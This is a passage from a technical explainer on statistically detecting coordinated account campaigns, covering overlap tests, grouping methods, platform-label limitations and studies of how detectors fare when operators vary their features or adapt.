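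To limit masking, an investigator can estimate each feature's popularity from accounts that are unlikely to belong to the campaign. These could be accounts sampled before the campaign began, or current accounts with a long, well-documented history. In the example above, the six campaign features would be rare in either sample, whether the campaign had 20 accounts or 200.

Some features will not appear in the reference sample. Their estimated probability would be zero, so two accounts sharing just one of them would get a p-value of zero. The usual solution is to add a small amount to every count, for example by treating each feature as if one more account had it. The amount matters most for the rarest features, which are also the most persuasive, so the investigator should check whether a link still holds with a larger amount.

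An earlier sample can also underestimate how common a feature is among honest accounts, because they start using new features too. A news story or a new model version can make a phrase common overnight, but it would still look rare in last month's data. Sampling trusted accounts from the same week avoids this problem if they resemble the accounts under investigation in language and product. But an operator who buys or ages accounts may get some of them into the trusted sample.

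## How are linked pairs assembled into groups, and do the groups match known campaigns?

A validated link joins only two accounts, but a campaign may use hundreds, so an investigator has to combine linked pairs into groups. Several methods can do this, and they may produce different groups even on a very small network.

### Three ways to group six accounts

Suppose six validated links connect six accounts, P through U. P, Q and R are all linked to each other, R is linked to S, S to T, and T to U.

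The simplest method finds *connected components*. It puts two accounts in the same group if a path of links connects them. All six accounts then form one group, but only because of the link between R and S. If that link is false, the method has merged two unrelated groups.

In the earlier example of a 31-account campaign among 1,000 accounts, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure validated every pair with at least four shared features. About 30,000 pairs consist of one campaign account and one outsider, and an average of 1.3 of these should share four features by chance. The campaign's component would therefore include an innocent account about three times in four.

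*Community detection* looks for groups of accounts with many links inside each group and few between groups. The most common kind maximises *modularity*, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if every account kept its number of links but had random partners. Each group's expected share is the square of its share of all link ends.

Splitting the six accounts into two groups, P, Q, R and S, T, U, keeps five of the six links inside a group, a share of 0.83. The six links have 12 ends, seven in the first group and five in the second, so the expected share is (7/12)² + (5/12)² = 0.51. The modularity is the difference between the two shares, 0.32. No other division scores higher, and putting all six accounts in one group scores 0.

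Another option is to look for a dense core. The investigator finds the *2-core* by deleting every account with fewer than two links and repeating this until every remaining account has at least two. U goes first, which leaves T with only one link, so T goes next and then S.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Connected components | One group: P, Q, R, S, T, U |
| Modularity | Two groups: P, Q, R and S, T, U |
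| 2-core | One group: P, Q, R |

The investigator has to look at the features behind the link between R and S to tell which grouping is right, because the links alone cannot show it. If R and S match only because both copied a public prompt, modularity gives the right groups. But if one operator opened the accounts one after another and reused some material from each in the next, all six belong together.

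Modularity can also merge two groups because of links elsewhere in the network. Merging two groups raises modularity whenever the number of links between them exceeds *d*₁*d*₂/2*m*, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the numbers of link ends in the groups and *m* is the number of links in the whole network. In the example, this limit is 7 × 5 ÷ 12 = 2.9, so a single link is not enough to merge them. If the network also has 12 links among other accounts, none of which are linked to these six, the limit drops to 35 ÷ 36 = 0.97. A single link is then enough, and maximizing modularity puts all six accounts in one group.

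Bongiorno and colleagues mention this problem, known as the resolution limit, and add that very different divisions of a network can have almost the same modularity. An investigator can reduce the effect of the resolution limit by applying modularity to each connected component separately, and can run the algorithm several times to see whether the divisions differ.

Cores have the opposite weakness of discarding real but sparse groups. Pacheco and colleagues linked Twitter accounts that had used the same username at different times. Some groups were shaped like stars, with one central account that took usernames from many others. The earlier owners often got their names back, presumably after paying a ransom. The outer accounts in a pure star have only one link each, so a 2-core would delete the whole group.

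The largest component in that network had 722 accounts, which shared 181 usernames. Community detection divided it into 13 subgroups. Pacheco and colleagues suspect that these were different campaigns run by the same people at different times, but they did not investigate this. If so, accounts in the same component had a common operator but were not necessarily used together.

Removing weak links first helps, whichever grouping method the investigator chooses. Bongiorno and colleagues also applied modularity to the unfiltered network in their artificial data, where any shared feature counted as a link. As they misplaced more of the connections, the algorithm began to merge separate groups. When they had misplaced between 50% and 70%, it recovered the true groups more accurately from links that had passed the false discovery rate procedure than from the unfiltered network.

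### Can a group be significant when its links are not?

Thirty accounts that all resemble each other slightly may be better evidence of coordination than two that resemble each other a lot. Iannucci and colleagues, whose October 2026 study tested the timing of actions on Twitter, worked out when such a group becomes detectable. They give each pair a score of −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is its p-value. The score averages 0 for uncoordinated pairs. If *k* of *n* accounts are coordinated, one standard method can detect their presence when the average score within the group exceeds:

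√*n* ÷ (*k* − 1)

For 31 accounts among 1,000, this limit is 1.05, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.13, so no pair would need to be significant by itself. For 31 accounts among a million, the limit is 33 and the typical p-value would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵. That is stricter than the Bonferroni threshold of 10⁻¹³ for single pairs, so looking for the group as a whole no longer helps.

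The formula is an approximation for large networks, and it assumes that every pair has a p-value and that these p-values are independent. It fits overlap tests on rare features poorly, because most pairs share none of these features and have a p-value of exactly 1.

Real data also contain many dense groups that are not the operation. Iannucci and colleagues searched 199 combinations of operation and action type, and in 190 they found a group denser than expected under a null model that kept each account's daily rhythm. They then used a hypergeometric test to check whether the group contained more of the operation's accounts than a random group of the same size, and it did in only 112 combinations. A dense group therefore shows that some accounts behave alike, but they may be fans or spammers with no connection to the operation.

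### Combining evidence from several kinds of feature

Two accounts may share some hashtags, links and reposts, with none of these overlaps strong enough on its own to link them. An investigator then has a p-value for each kind of feature and needs to combine them.

One option is to keep only the smallest p-value. This makes sense if operators usually coordinate in one way, but it ignores any evidence from the other kinds of coordination. It also makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. With three independent tests, the probability that at least one p-value is 0.1 or lower is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.3 here, and it is valid even if the tests are dependent.

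The other option is to multiply the p-values, so that several moderately small values add up to strong evidence. Three p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.001. But that product is not itself a p-value, because many other combinations have a product at least as small, for example 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. If the tests are independent, the probability of a product of *t* or less from three p-values is:

*t* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2), where *L* = −ln(*t*)

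For *t* = 0.001, this gives 0.032, about 32 times the raw product. The calculation is known as Fisher's method.

Fisher's method fails if the tests are dependent. In the extreme case, all three measure the same thing and always give the same p-value. Three values of 0.001 then have a product of 10⁻⁹, which Fisher's method converts to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The correct combined p-value is 0.001, because the second and third tests added no information.

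Real features lie between these extremes. A single tweet can contain both a hashtag and a link, and someone who reposts a newspaper's articles will probably use its hashtags too. A copied prompt template would have the same effect in a provider's logs. Rewiring the whole table at once, so that features from the same message move together, would preserve some of this dependence. The investigator could then compare the real product with the products from the rewired tables.

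Combining more kinds of evidence does not always improve the groups. Iannucci and colleagues used Fisher's method to pool seven types of action. Under the null model that worked best, the median F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.19 for the pooled data and 0.69 for single types of action with a strong enough signal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pooling, since the pooled search had to find nearly the whole operation among more accounts. But different parts of the operation also used different types of action. Pairs had p-values for an average of only 1.34 of the seven types, so there was little to combine.

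Pacheco and colleagues saw something similar in tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation. When they combined shared reposts with shared links, the two kinds of evidence produced separate clusters, which suggested two independent campaigns.

### Nine operations on Twitter

Much of this research follows Pacheco and colleagues' four-step framework. The investigator chooses a trace of suspicious behaviour, builds a table of accounts and features, converts it into a network of similar accounts, and looks for clusters. Pacheco and colleagues recommended checking the clusters by hand, because the method cannot distinguish malicious coordination from a legitimate campaign.

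Silva and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that framework, supplied the missing null model in October 2026 and tested it on nine information operations. Their Twitter data covered about 19 million posts by 152,000 accounts. About 10,000 of the accounts belonged to the operations, and the rest were controls that had discussed related topics on the same dates.

Silva and colleagues used three indicators: reposts, hashtags and links. For each indicator, they first kept accounts with at least ten relevant posts, then features that at least ten accounts had used, and finally accounts with at least ten of those features. They gave rare features more weight and measured the cosine similarity of every pair of accounts.

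They found the p-value by drawing random features for accounts as active as the real pair, choosing popular features more often. They did this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels and counted how often the random similarity was at least as high as the real one. This is why the two Cuban pairs described earlier got such different p-values, even though both had a similarity of about 0.74.

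Because of the number of draws, no p-value can be lower than about 10⁻⁵. In the Cuban data, 1,933 accounts passed the filters, giving almost 1.9 million pairs and a Bonferroni threshold of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. No pair could pass that threshold on one indicator, however similar the accounts were. Silva and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests and used the p-values only to rank accounts.

They also found that fewer than 1% of about 800,000 linked pairs in the Cuban hashtag data had a p-value below 0.01. A well-calibrated test would put about 1% of pairs there even without any coordination. The null model therefore probably overestimates the similarity expected by chance, perhaps because it draws from every popular hashtag while real people stay with a few topics.

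To score an account, they combined its p-values twice, first across the three indicators for each pair and then across all of the account's pairs. At each stage, they tried both taking the smallest value and multiplying the values. They also tried two scores based on a network linking pairs with a combined value of 0.05 or less. One counts an account's links, and the other, *eigenvector centrality*, is high for accounts whose partners are well connected. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit (2023)* had earlier explored using similarity networks to find the accounts that drive an operation. According to its abstract, the usual ways of filtering such networks did not work consistently across campaigns.

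Silva and colleagues judged the rankings mainly by their AUC, in this case the probability that a randomly chosen operation account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account, with a tie counting as half. The table gives the number of accounts left after filtering and the AUC of three of the eight variants:

| Operation | Operation accounts | Control accounts | Smallest p-value at both stages | Product at both stages | Eigenvector centrality |
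|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
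| Mean | | | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The eigenvector column uses the smallest p-value across indicators. Multiplying at both stages gave the best average, but Silva and colleagues say the results vary too much between operations to recommend one variant. The ranking for Iran 6 was worse than random. Its AUC of 0.34 means that a control account ranked as more suspicious than an operation account about two times in three.

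The smallest p-value probably works poorly in part because many accounts have at least one pair at or near the floor, so the ranking cannot separate them. The product avoids this, but it partly measures how many partners an account has. If an innocent account's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each extra partner typically divides its product by about 2.7. With 100 such partners, the account would score around 10⁻⁴³. A campaign account with five partners, all at the floor on a single indicator, would score only 10⁻²⁵ and so look less suspicious.

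Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) explain in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* that the data include each operation account's entire history, sometimes covering years, but at most 100 posts from each control account. The filters in the new study kept half of the operation accounts but only 3.5% of the controls, reducing the comparison from 152,000 accounts to about 10,000. The remaining operation accounts may still have had more partners simply because their histories were longer. The null model adjusts each p-value for activity, but it does not adjust the number of p-values multiplied together.

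Silva and colleagues list several other limits. They ignored when accounts acted, and estimated popularity from data that included the operations themselves. They removed tracking codes from links but did not otherwise merge different versions of the same address. Their random draws only approximate a full reshuffle of the table. The null model ignores topics and communities, so some of the flagged similarity may come from shared interests. Because indicators and partners are not independent, the combined scores are not calibrated p-values.

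### What timing and account details add

Two other approaches use information that a simple overlap count leaves out. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of accounts more weight the sooner one acts after the other on the same item. It divides that weight by the number of other accounts that acted on the item, so a match on a viral post counts for little. Reposts, hashtags, mentions and links each form a network layer with its own time scale, and a community detection algorithm looks for groups across all four.

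The researchers compared 20 methods, including several versions of their own, on 26 Twitter operations. Their main measure, weighted precision, is higher when a method puts an operation's accounts into groups with few outsiders. The four-layer method had the best average rank on this measure, 3.12. A method that linked accounts mentioning the same user within five minutes came in at 3.38, but it did better on the average over all six measures (4.74 against 5.10). The hashtag sequence method from Pacheco and colleagues had an average rank of 13.35 on weighted precision.

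The four-layer method tends to split an operation into small groups that contain few outside accounts. For the UAE operation, its best group contained essentially no outsiders but only 3% of the operation's accounts. An investigator could trust that the accounts in such a group belong to the campaign, but would need other ways to find the rest.

Timing helped with Iran 6, the operation on which Silva and colleagues' ranking did worse than chance. A method that linked accounts for using the same hashtag within five minutes put 36% of the operation's accounts into one group with almost no control accounts. The researchers used the labels to pick the best group, so an investigator without labels might not have known which one to examine. Still, timing revealed a clear pattern that feature overlap missed, at least in this test.

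Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, combine what accounts post with what they look like. They start with five weak warning signs:

- no profile description
- fewer than 100 tweets
- text that several accounts have repeated more than ten times in total
- an unusual posting app
- more than 100 tweets a day on average

They then pick the 40 hashtags whose users show these signs at the most unusual rates. A Bayesian model, which starts from prior assumptions and updates them with data, sorts the accounts into one large ordinary group and up to three small suspicious ones. It estimates how common each sign and hashtag is in each group.

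They tested the model on four Twitter topics, in which between 0.05% and 0.3% of accounts belonged to a known operation. At such low rates, a model can have a high ROC AUC and still raise many false alarms, so they used the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average precision as an investigator works down the ranking until they have found every operation account. A random ranking's score equals the operation's share of accounts.

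| Topic | Random ranking | Warning signs only | Hashtags only | Both | Both, trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.0030 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong | 0.0021 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US election debates | 0.00053 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.0017 | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Using both kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone on every topic, which supports combining them when they differ enough. On Black Lives Matter, though, even a score 76 times that of a random ranking means most flagged accounts would be innocent. The results also changed substantially between runs, so Smith and colleagues averaged 20 runs for three topics and 40 for Black Lives Matter.

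These numbers cannot be compared directly with those of Silva and colleagues, who used a different measure and a sample in which half the accounts belonged to operations. The test by Smith and colleagues is closer to what a provider would face, because most of the accounts in it were innocent, as most of a provider's customers are. But it also used public tweets, and a provider would need to find its own warning signs, such as disposable email addresses.

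### What platform labels can and cannot prove

All these tests count an account as coordinated if Twitter attributed it to an information operation. Twitter's 2018 definition, quoted in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), covers manipulation that the company could reliably link to a government or state-linked actor. Twitter could also use its private records, so a method that finds the same accounts from public posts alone has probably detected something real.

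The labels do not show which accounts worked together. An operation may have had several teams with little contact, so a method that splits it into groups is not necessarily wrong. The boundaries between operations are uncertain too. According to Seckin and colleagues, Twitter's documentation would justify merging three of the Iranian datasets into one. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* combined accounts linked to Egypt and the UAE because both sets mainly targeted Iran and Qatar.

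A labeled account may also have posted material that wasn't part of the campaign. The datasets include each account's whole history, and an operator may have hijacked an account that an ordinary person had used for years. Features from before the takeover would then dilute the account's overlap with the rest of the campaign.

The absence of a label is even weaker evidence. Seckin and colleagues chose control accounts that had used the same hashtags as an operation on the same day. If one of those hashtags was #crypto, the controls could include a network of cryptocurrency spammers. A method that found the spammers would correctly detect coordination, but the benchmark would count every one of them as a false positive. This may have happened with Iran 6, although Silva and colleagues did not check.

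The benchmark also leaves out operations that Twitter never found. If Twitter mostly caught operators who reused material or posted in unison, methods that look for the same signs will seem better than they are. Iannucci and colleagues suggest this as another possible reason their most lenient null models did best. Twitter may never have labeled accounts that imitate the daily rhythms of real users.

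Labels also depend on the rules at the time. Meta's 2019 definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour required fake accounts to be central to the operation. In 2021, Meta added a separate category, which a group left unlabelled in 2019 could now fall under, for networks of mostly genuine users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. Twitter's definition excludes fraud and covert distillation unless a state is involved, so success on these datasets is weak evidence of how well a method would find the commercial misuse described in much of Anthropic's reports.

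Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting an artificial campaign in real data, because they then know every account in it.

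## What happens when operators deliberately vary their features?

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of linking honest accounts by mistake, as long as the null model fits them, but there is no similar guarantee that the test will find a campaign. The test's *power*, or its chance of finding a campaign, depends on how many features the campaign's accounts still share, which the operator controls. An operator can run two accounts that share no features, in which case their p-value is 1.

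### How quickly does a link disappear?

Suppose an operator gives every account the same kit of 12 features, such as phrases, templates and links. Accounts A and B still have 50 and 40 features in all, from a universe of 10,000. Each account keeps each kit feature with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with an ordinary one. A kit feature adds to the overlap only if both accounts keep it, so if each keeps 70% of the kit, they share on average only 49% of it.

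The table gives the probability that the test links A and B, including occasional coincidental matches. The Bonferroni correction requires an overlap of four when the investigator starts from one known account among 1,000, six when testing every pair among 1,000, and ten when testing every pair among a million.

| Share of the kit each account keeps | Kit features still shared, on average | Chance of a link if 4 are needed | If 6 are needed | If 10 are needed |
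|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 9.7 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 62% |
| 80% | 7.7 | 99% | 91% | 16% |
| 70% | 5.9 | 92% | 61% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 39% | 7% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 1.1 | 3% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

The size of the search matters as much as the variation. If 80% of the kit stays in place, the test would almost certainly link B to a known account A, but in a search of a million accounts it would miss the pair five times out of six.

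The search can miss most pairs and still find most of a campaign. A campaign of 31 accounts has 465 pairs. If each account keeps half the kit, the search among 1,000 accounts finds about 7% of these pairs, or 33 links. That is about two links per account, which is probably enough to connect most of the group. If each account keeps 30%, the expected number of links is less than one, and the search misses the campaign.

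An operator could also replace the whole kit for each new batch of accounts. Accounts within a batch would be as easy to link as before, but accounts from different batches would match only by chance.

Ordinary activity also weakens the evidence. Six shared features give A and B a p-value of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. If the two accounts had three times as many features, 150 and 120, and still shared only six, the p-value would be 0.009. Anthropic's reports describe resellers who mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, which would have weakened the evidence whether or not they intended it.

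### Is it suspicious to share nothing?

If an operator removes every common feature, the accounts might overlap less than honest accounts do. A hypergeometric test can check for this by summing the probabilities of the observed overlap and all smaller overlaps. But 82% of random pairs the size of A and B share no features, so the test could never single out A and B.

An overlap of zero is unusual only between much more active accounts. In a universe of 10,000 features, two accounts would need about 172 features each for the probability of sharing none to fall below 0.05, and about 400 each to pass a Bonferroni threshold for all pairs among 1,000 accounts. Unequal popularity raises the expected overlap, but not enough to make zero overlap unusual. In the earlier example with 100 popular features, the expected overlap was 2, and about 14% of pairs would share nothing.

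Miccichè and Mantegna warn that testing for both too much and too little overlap usually lowers the power to find either, because pairs that share nothing then count as tests. An investigator who already counts every pair loses little power, since adding the second test only halves the threshold. A and B would still need six shared features, and the test for too little overlap would never find anything.

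Combining many pairs gives a stronger test. Six accounts of this size form 15 pairs, and the chance that no pair shares a feature is about 5%. For 31 accounts, it is below 10⁻⁴⁰. But the investigator needs some other reason to group the accounts, and honest people who write in different languages also share no features.

### Campaigns planted among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how detectors cope with varied campaigns by planting artificial ones in public posts from Telegram, a messaging app whose channels broadcast to subscribers. They used about 1.07 million messages that 195 channels published between March and August 2025. A fifth of the messages were about the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

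Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote their posts in the style of real channels. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day about the news and, in most campaigns, four more that promoted a fictional story. The campaigns differed in whether the channels copied the story, paraphrased it, translated it or retold it in their own voice, and in whether they posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours. Some campaigns also included a link. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried 20 combinations and generated each three times.

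They compared five detectors, which looked for:

- the same text within an hour
- the same link within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute periods, more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar words within six hours
- similar meaning within six hours, measured with embeddings that work across languages

To avoid ranking busy news channels first, they divided each pair's number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. A channel's score was the sum of its five strongest ties. The first two detectors depend on exact shared features, as a hypergeometric test does, though none of the detectors is such a test.

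The table shows the AUC for some of the ten-channel campaigns, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Campaign | Same text | Same link | Same time | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
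| Paraphrased, spread out, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half English, half Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Vague story, paraphrased, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague story, own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Identical-text detection was perfect for copied campaigns but performed at or below chance for paraphrased ones. The link and timing detectors also worked only when the campaign left the kind of trace they measure. Detection based on similar words was more robust, partly because most of the fictional stories included distinctive invented names, but its AUC was still only 0.63 for a paraphrased campaign of five channels.

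Comparing meaning gave an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign with four story posts a day, including those in two languages. At one post a day, the AUC fell to 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for stories in each channel's own voice, and precision among the ten highest-ranked channels was only 0.10 and 0.03. Across the three versions of each campaign, the top-ten lists contained three campaign channels out of thirty for paraphrases and one out of thirty for stories in each channel's own voice. Picking channels at random would have done about as well, since campaign channels made up roughly 5% of the total.

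This failure happened because the quiet channels produced fewer matches. Their story made up about 9% of their posts instead of 29%, and some real channels resembled each other more than the quiet channels did. Vagueness was not the cause, because the same detector easily found the vague stories at four posts a day. The running example loses power in the same way, although this detector compares meanings instead of exact features.

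### Who gets flagged instead?

An investigator can lower the threshold to catch a quiet campaign, but this also flags more real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each threshold to catch 80% of the campaign's channels. With four story posts a day, the meaning detector then flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the campaign that posted once a day in each channel's own voice, it flagged 16.6%, or up to 32 real channels, while catching eight campaign channels.

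The errors fell unevenly across political perspectives. In that campaign, the detector wrongly flagged:

| Type of real channel | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The detector based on similar words had a different bias. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian or Arab ones. The Israeli percentage is rough because the group is so small. The difference is most likely because some honest channels relay the same agencies or echo the same official line. As with other dependence among honest accounts, the similarity is real but does not come from a hidden operator.

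### A background written by one model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put campaigns into a simulation of Telegram in which a language model played 100 real channels. The simulation replayed real messages from another 20 channels run by governments and state media. It ran hour by hour, and the model saw recent posts and decided what to write or forward.

All five detectors failed there. The meaning detector had found paraphrased campaigns perfectly among real channels, but its AUC for a similar campaign there was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. The detector based on similar words did about as well, and the other three were at or below chance. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, the meaning detector also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

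The main cause was that ordinary activity in the simulation already looked coordinated, because the simulated channels reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. With no campaign present, the median channel's similarity score was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times higher.

The simulated campaign channels also published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which diluted the campaign. Dilution alone probably does not explain the result. The story made up about 8% of these channels' posts, close to the 9% in the quiet campaigns among real channels, where the AUC was still 0.87 or higher.

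The simulation exaggerates the problem in some ways. About half of its messages concerned the conflict, compared with a quarter of the real ones, and a simple classifier could tell simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a single model, and other models might produce more varied channels. But they warn that real platforms could become more uniform as honest people write more with AI. A model provider's logs may already be closer to that uniformity, because every output in them comes from the provider's own models.

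A method that looks only at content also cannot distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has convinced. In each of two runs where some simulated channels could see a paraphrased campaign, 15 channels outside the campaign restated its story, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. In each run, 11 of the channels that the meaning detector wrongly flagged had picked up the story this way. When no outside channel could see the campaign, none restated its story.

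The planted campaigns are simpler than real ones. Their channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use older accounts. None of the campaigns changed its behavior after being detected.

### Operators who learn from the detector

Some operators change their methods when they are detected. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a group that the US government has linked to Russian foreign intelligence. The group allegedly used AI to build a system that detected when security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it was no longer flagged. This case concerns malware, but a ban gives the operator of many accounts similar feedback.

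Tian and Rizoiu simulated this kind of contest in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (November 2026), using public data from 20 Twitter operations. They trained software agents to imitate real campaign accounts and then to adapt while a detector trained against them. The agents chose the emotion of each post, whether to post or retweet, and how long to wait. A separate model wrote the text.

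The table shows F1 scores on test sets with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, where guessing gives about 0.5. The adaptive agents started from imitation alone, imitation with extra training to attract engagement, or imitation with extra training to evade a fixed detector.

| Detector | Familiar operations | Operations by a new actor | Agents from imitation | Agents from engagement training | Agents from evasion training |
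|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one account | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Network of similar accounts | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Trained against many adaptive agents | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The network detector, which combines several kinds of similarity between accounts, lost much of its accuracy but did better than the text detector in every test. This supports comparing accounts with each other, because an agent that changes its style may still resemble the rest of its campaign. But the network detector's score had already dropped from 0.89 to 0.70 on archived operations by a new actor, where no one had adapted to it.

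Evading detection also conflicted with gaining engagement. Agents that Tian and Rizoiu rewarded only for engagement learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, much as the archived campaigns had, and a fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92 during training. Agents rewarded for both goals survived detection less often than those rewarded for evasion alone, by 3 to 12 percentage points depending on how they had started. An operator who wants a large audience may therefore be unable to vary everything. The evidence is indirect, because another model predicted the engagement and no real people read the posts.

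After training on the adaptive agents, the detector missed 15% of them, down from 43%. Tian and Rizoiu then froze the detector and trained new agents against it, and those agents evaded it 18% to 23% of the time. The detector also flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. At that rate, a provider would flag 100,000 of every million honest customers. A hypergeometric test isn't trained, so investigators using it would have to adapt by choosing better features.

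### Many campaigns still repeat themselves

The results so far describe what operators could do, but Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) show in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* that a very large number vary their features little or not at all. They studied posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had labelled as Japanese, focusing on accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. They counted a text as coordinated if several accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it repeatedly, and an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

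By this definition, 734,173 accounts were coordinated, or 69% of the Chinese-language accounts with enough posts to classify. Their 495 million posts contained only 545,291 distinct texts after cleaning. Most advertised ways to make money, offered good wishes or had no recoverable message, and only 0.038% made political claims. By the time of the study, X had suspended 96.79% of these accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts.

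The accounts varied their posts, but crudely. The most common text, a phrase about an opportunity to make money, appeared in 65.6 million posts. Only 2,327 of these matched it exactly before cleaning, but the rest matched once Ichikawa and colleagues removed emoji, spaces, links and usernames.

The texts also changed over time. During the surge of May to July 2025, 78% of posts used texts that had not appeared in April, although many were new versions of the same money-making message. The median account was active for only 1.8 days. This looks like an operator replacing the whole kit for each batch, so comparing accounts within a short period should work better than comparing them across months.

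Even so, the hypergeometric test might do badly on these accounts. An account that posts one text a thousand times has only one feature, so its overlap with any other account is at most one. Also, when 69% of the accounts in a table are coordinated, their features look normal, which is the masking problem again. Ichikawa and colleagues avoided both problems by counting repetitions directly.

The study could only find accounts that repeated themselves, so it cannot show how many campaigns vary their wording more thoroughly. Ichikawa and colleagues say they would have missed campaigns with varied or AI-written text. The suspensions support their method, but X may also find repetitive accounts more easily than others. The result is also specific to this part of the platform, since 63% of the Chinese-language accounts met the definition in March 2025, compared with 10.7% of the Japanese-language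 ones.

Operators who plan to avoid detection can still leave traces elsewhere. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced comments against American data centres. The operators planned to keep their Facebook accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice coordination, but they had ChatGPT edit the reports that contained this plan, so OpenAI could read it.

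OpenAI linked a second group to a wider network on X partly because accounts from both had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post, and all appeared to be fake, created in late 2025 with few or no followers. The second group also reused images from an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

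Varied posts on a platform can come from a single request to a model provider. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces six posts by six X accounts that all matched one batch of comments a single ChatGPT account had generated. If each comment was worded differently, comparing exact texts on X would find no overlap, but the provider could see the whole batch.

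In other cases there is little generated text to match. According to Antoniuk, much of what the Social Research Center published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

### Which features cost more to vary?

Operators can change some features with almost no effort, so investigators should prefer features that are hard to change. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to change the features of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They scored each of 30 features by how long it would take to change, with one meaning within a day and four meaning weeks of work. For each detected site, they then calculated the set of changes with the lowest total score that would make the site look legitimate to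 a classifier.

Four types of classifier had AUCs of at least 0.979 on unchanged sites, but the median effort needed to evade each was only two units, and most of the changes involved the same three easy-to-change features. Removing many of the easy-to-change features barely helped while an influential one remained. When Allagan and colleagues also ruled out full changes to the hard-to-change features, between 17% and 19% of sites could no longer evade three of the four classifiers. The dataset is old and the effort values are the researchers' own estimates, but neither affects the basic argument that if a site can escape by changing one easy-to-change feature, a better classifier using the same features cannot prevent it.

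An overlap test is less fragile in one respect, because losing one shared feature lowers the count by only one. If linking two accounts requires six shared features and they share eight that are hard to vary, the operator can change all the others without breaking the link. With only three such features, the link depends on others that the operator can change at any time.

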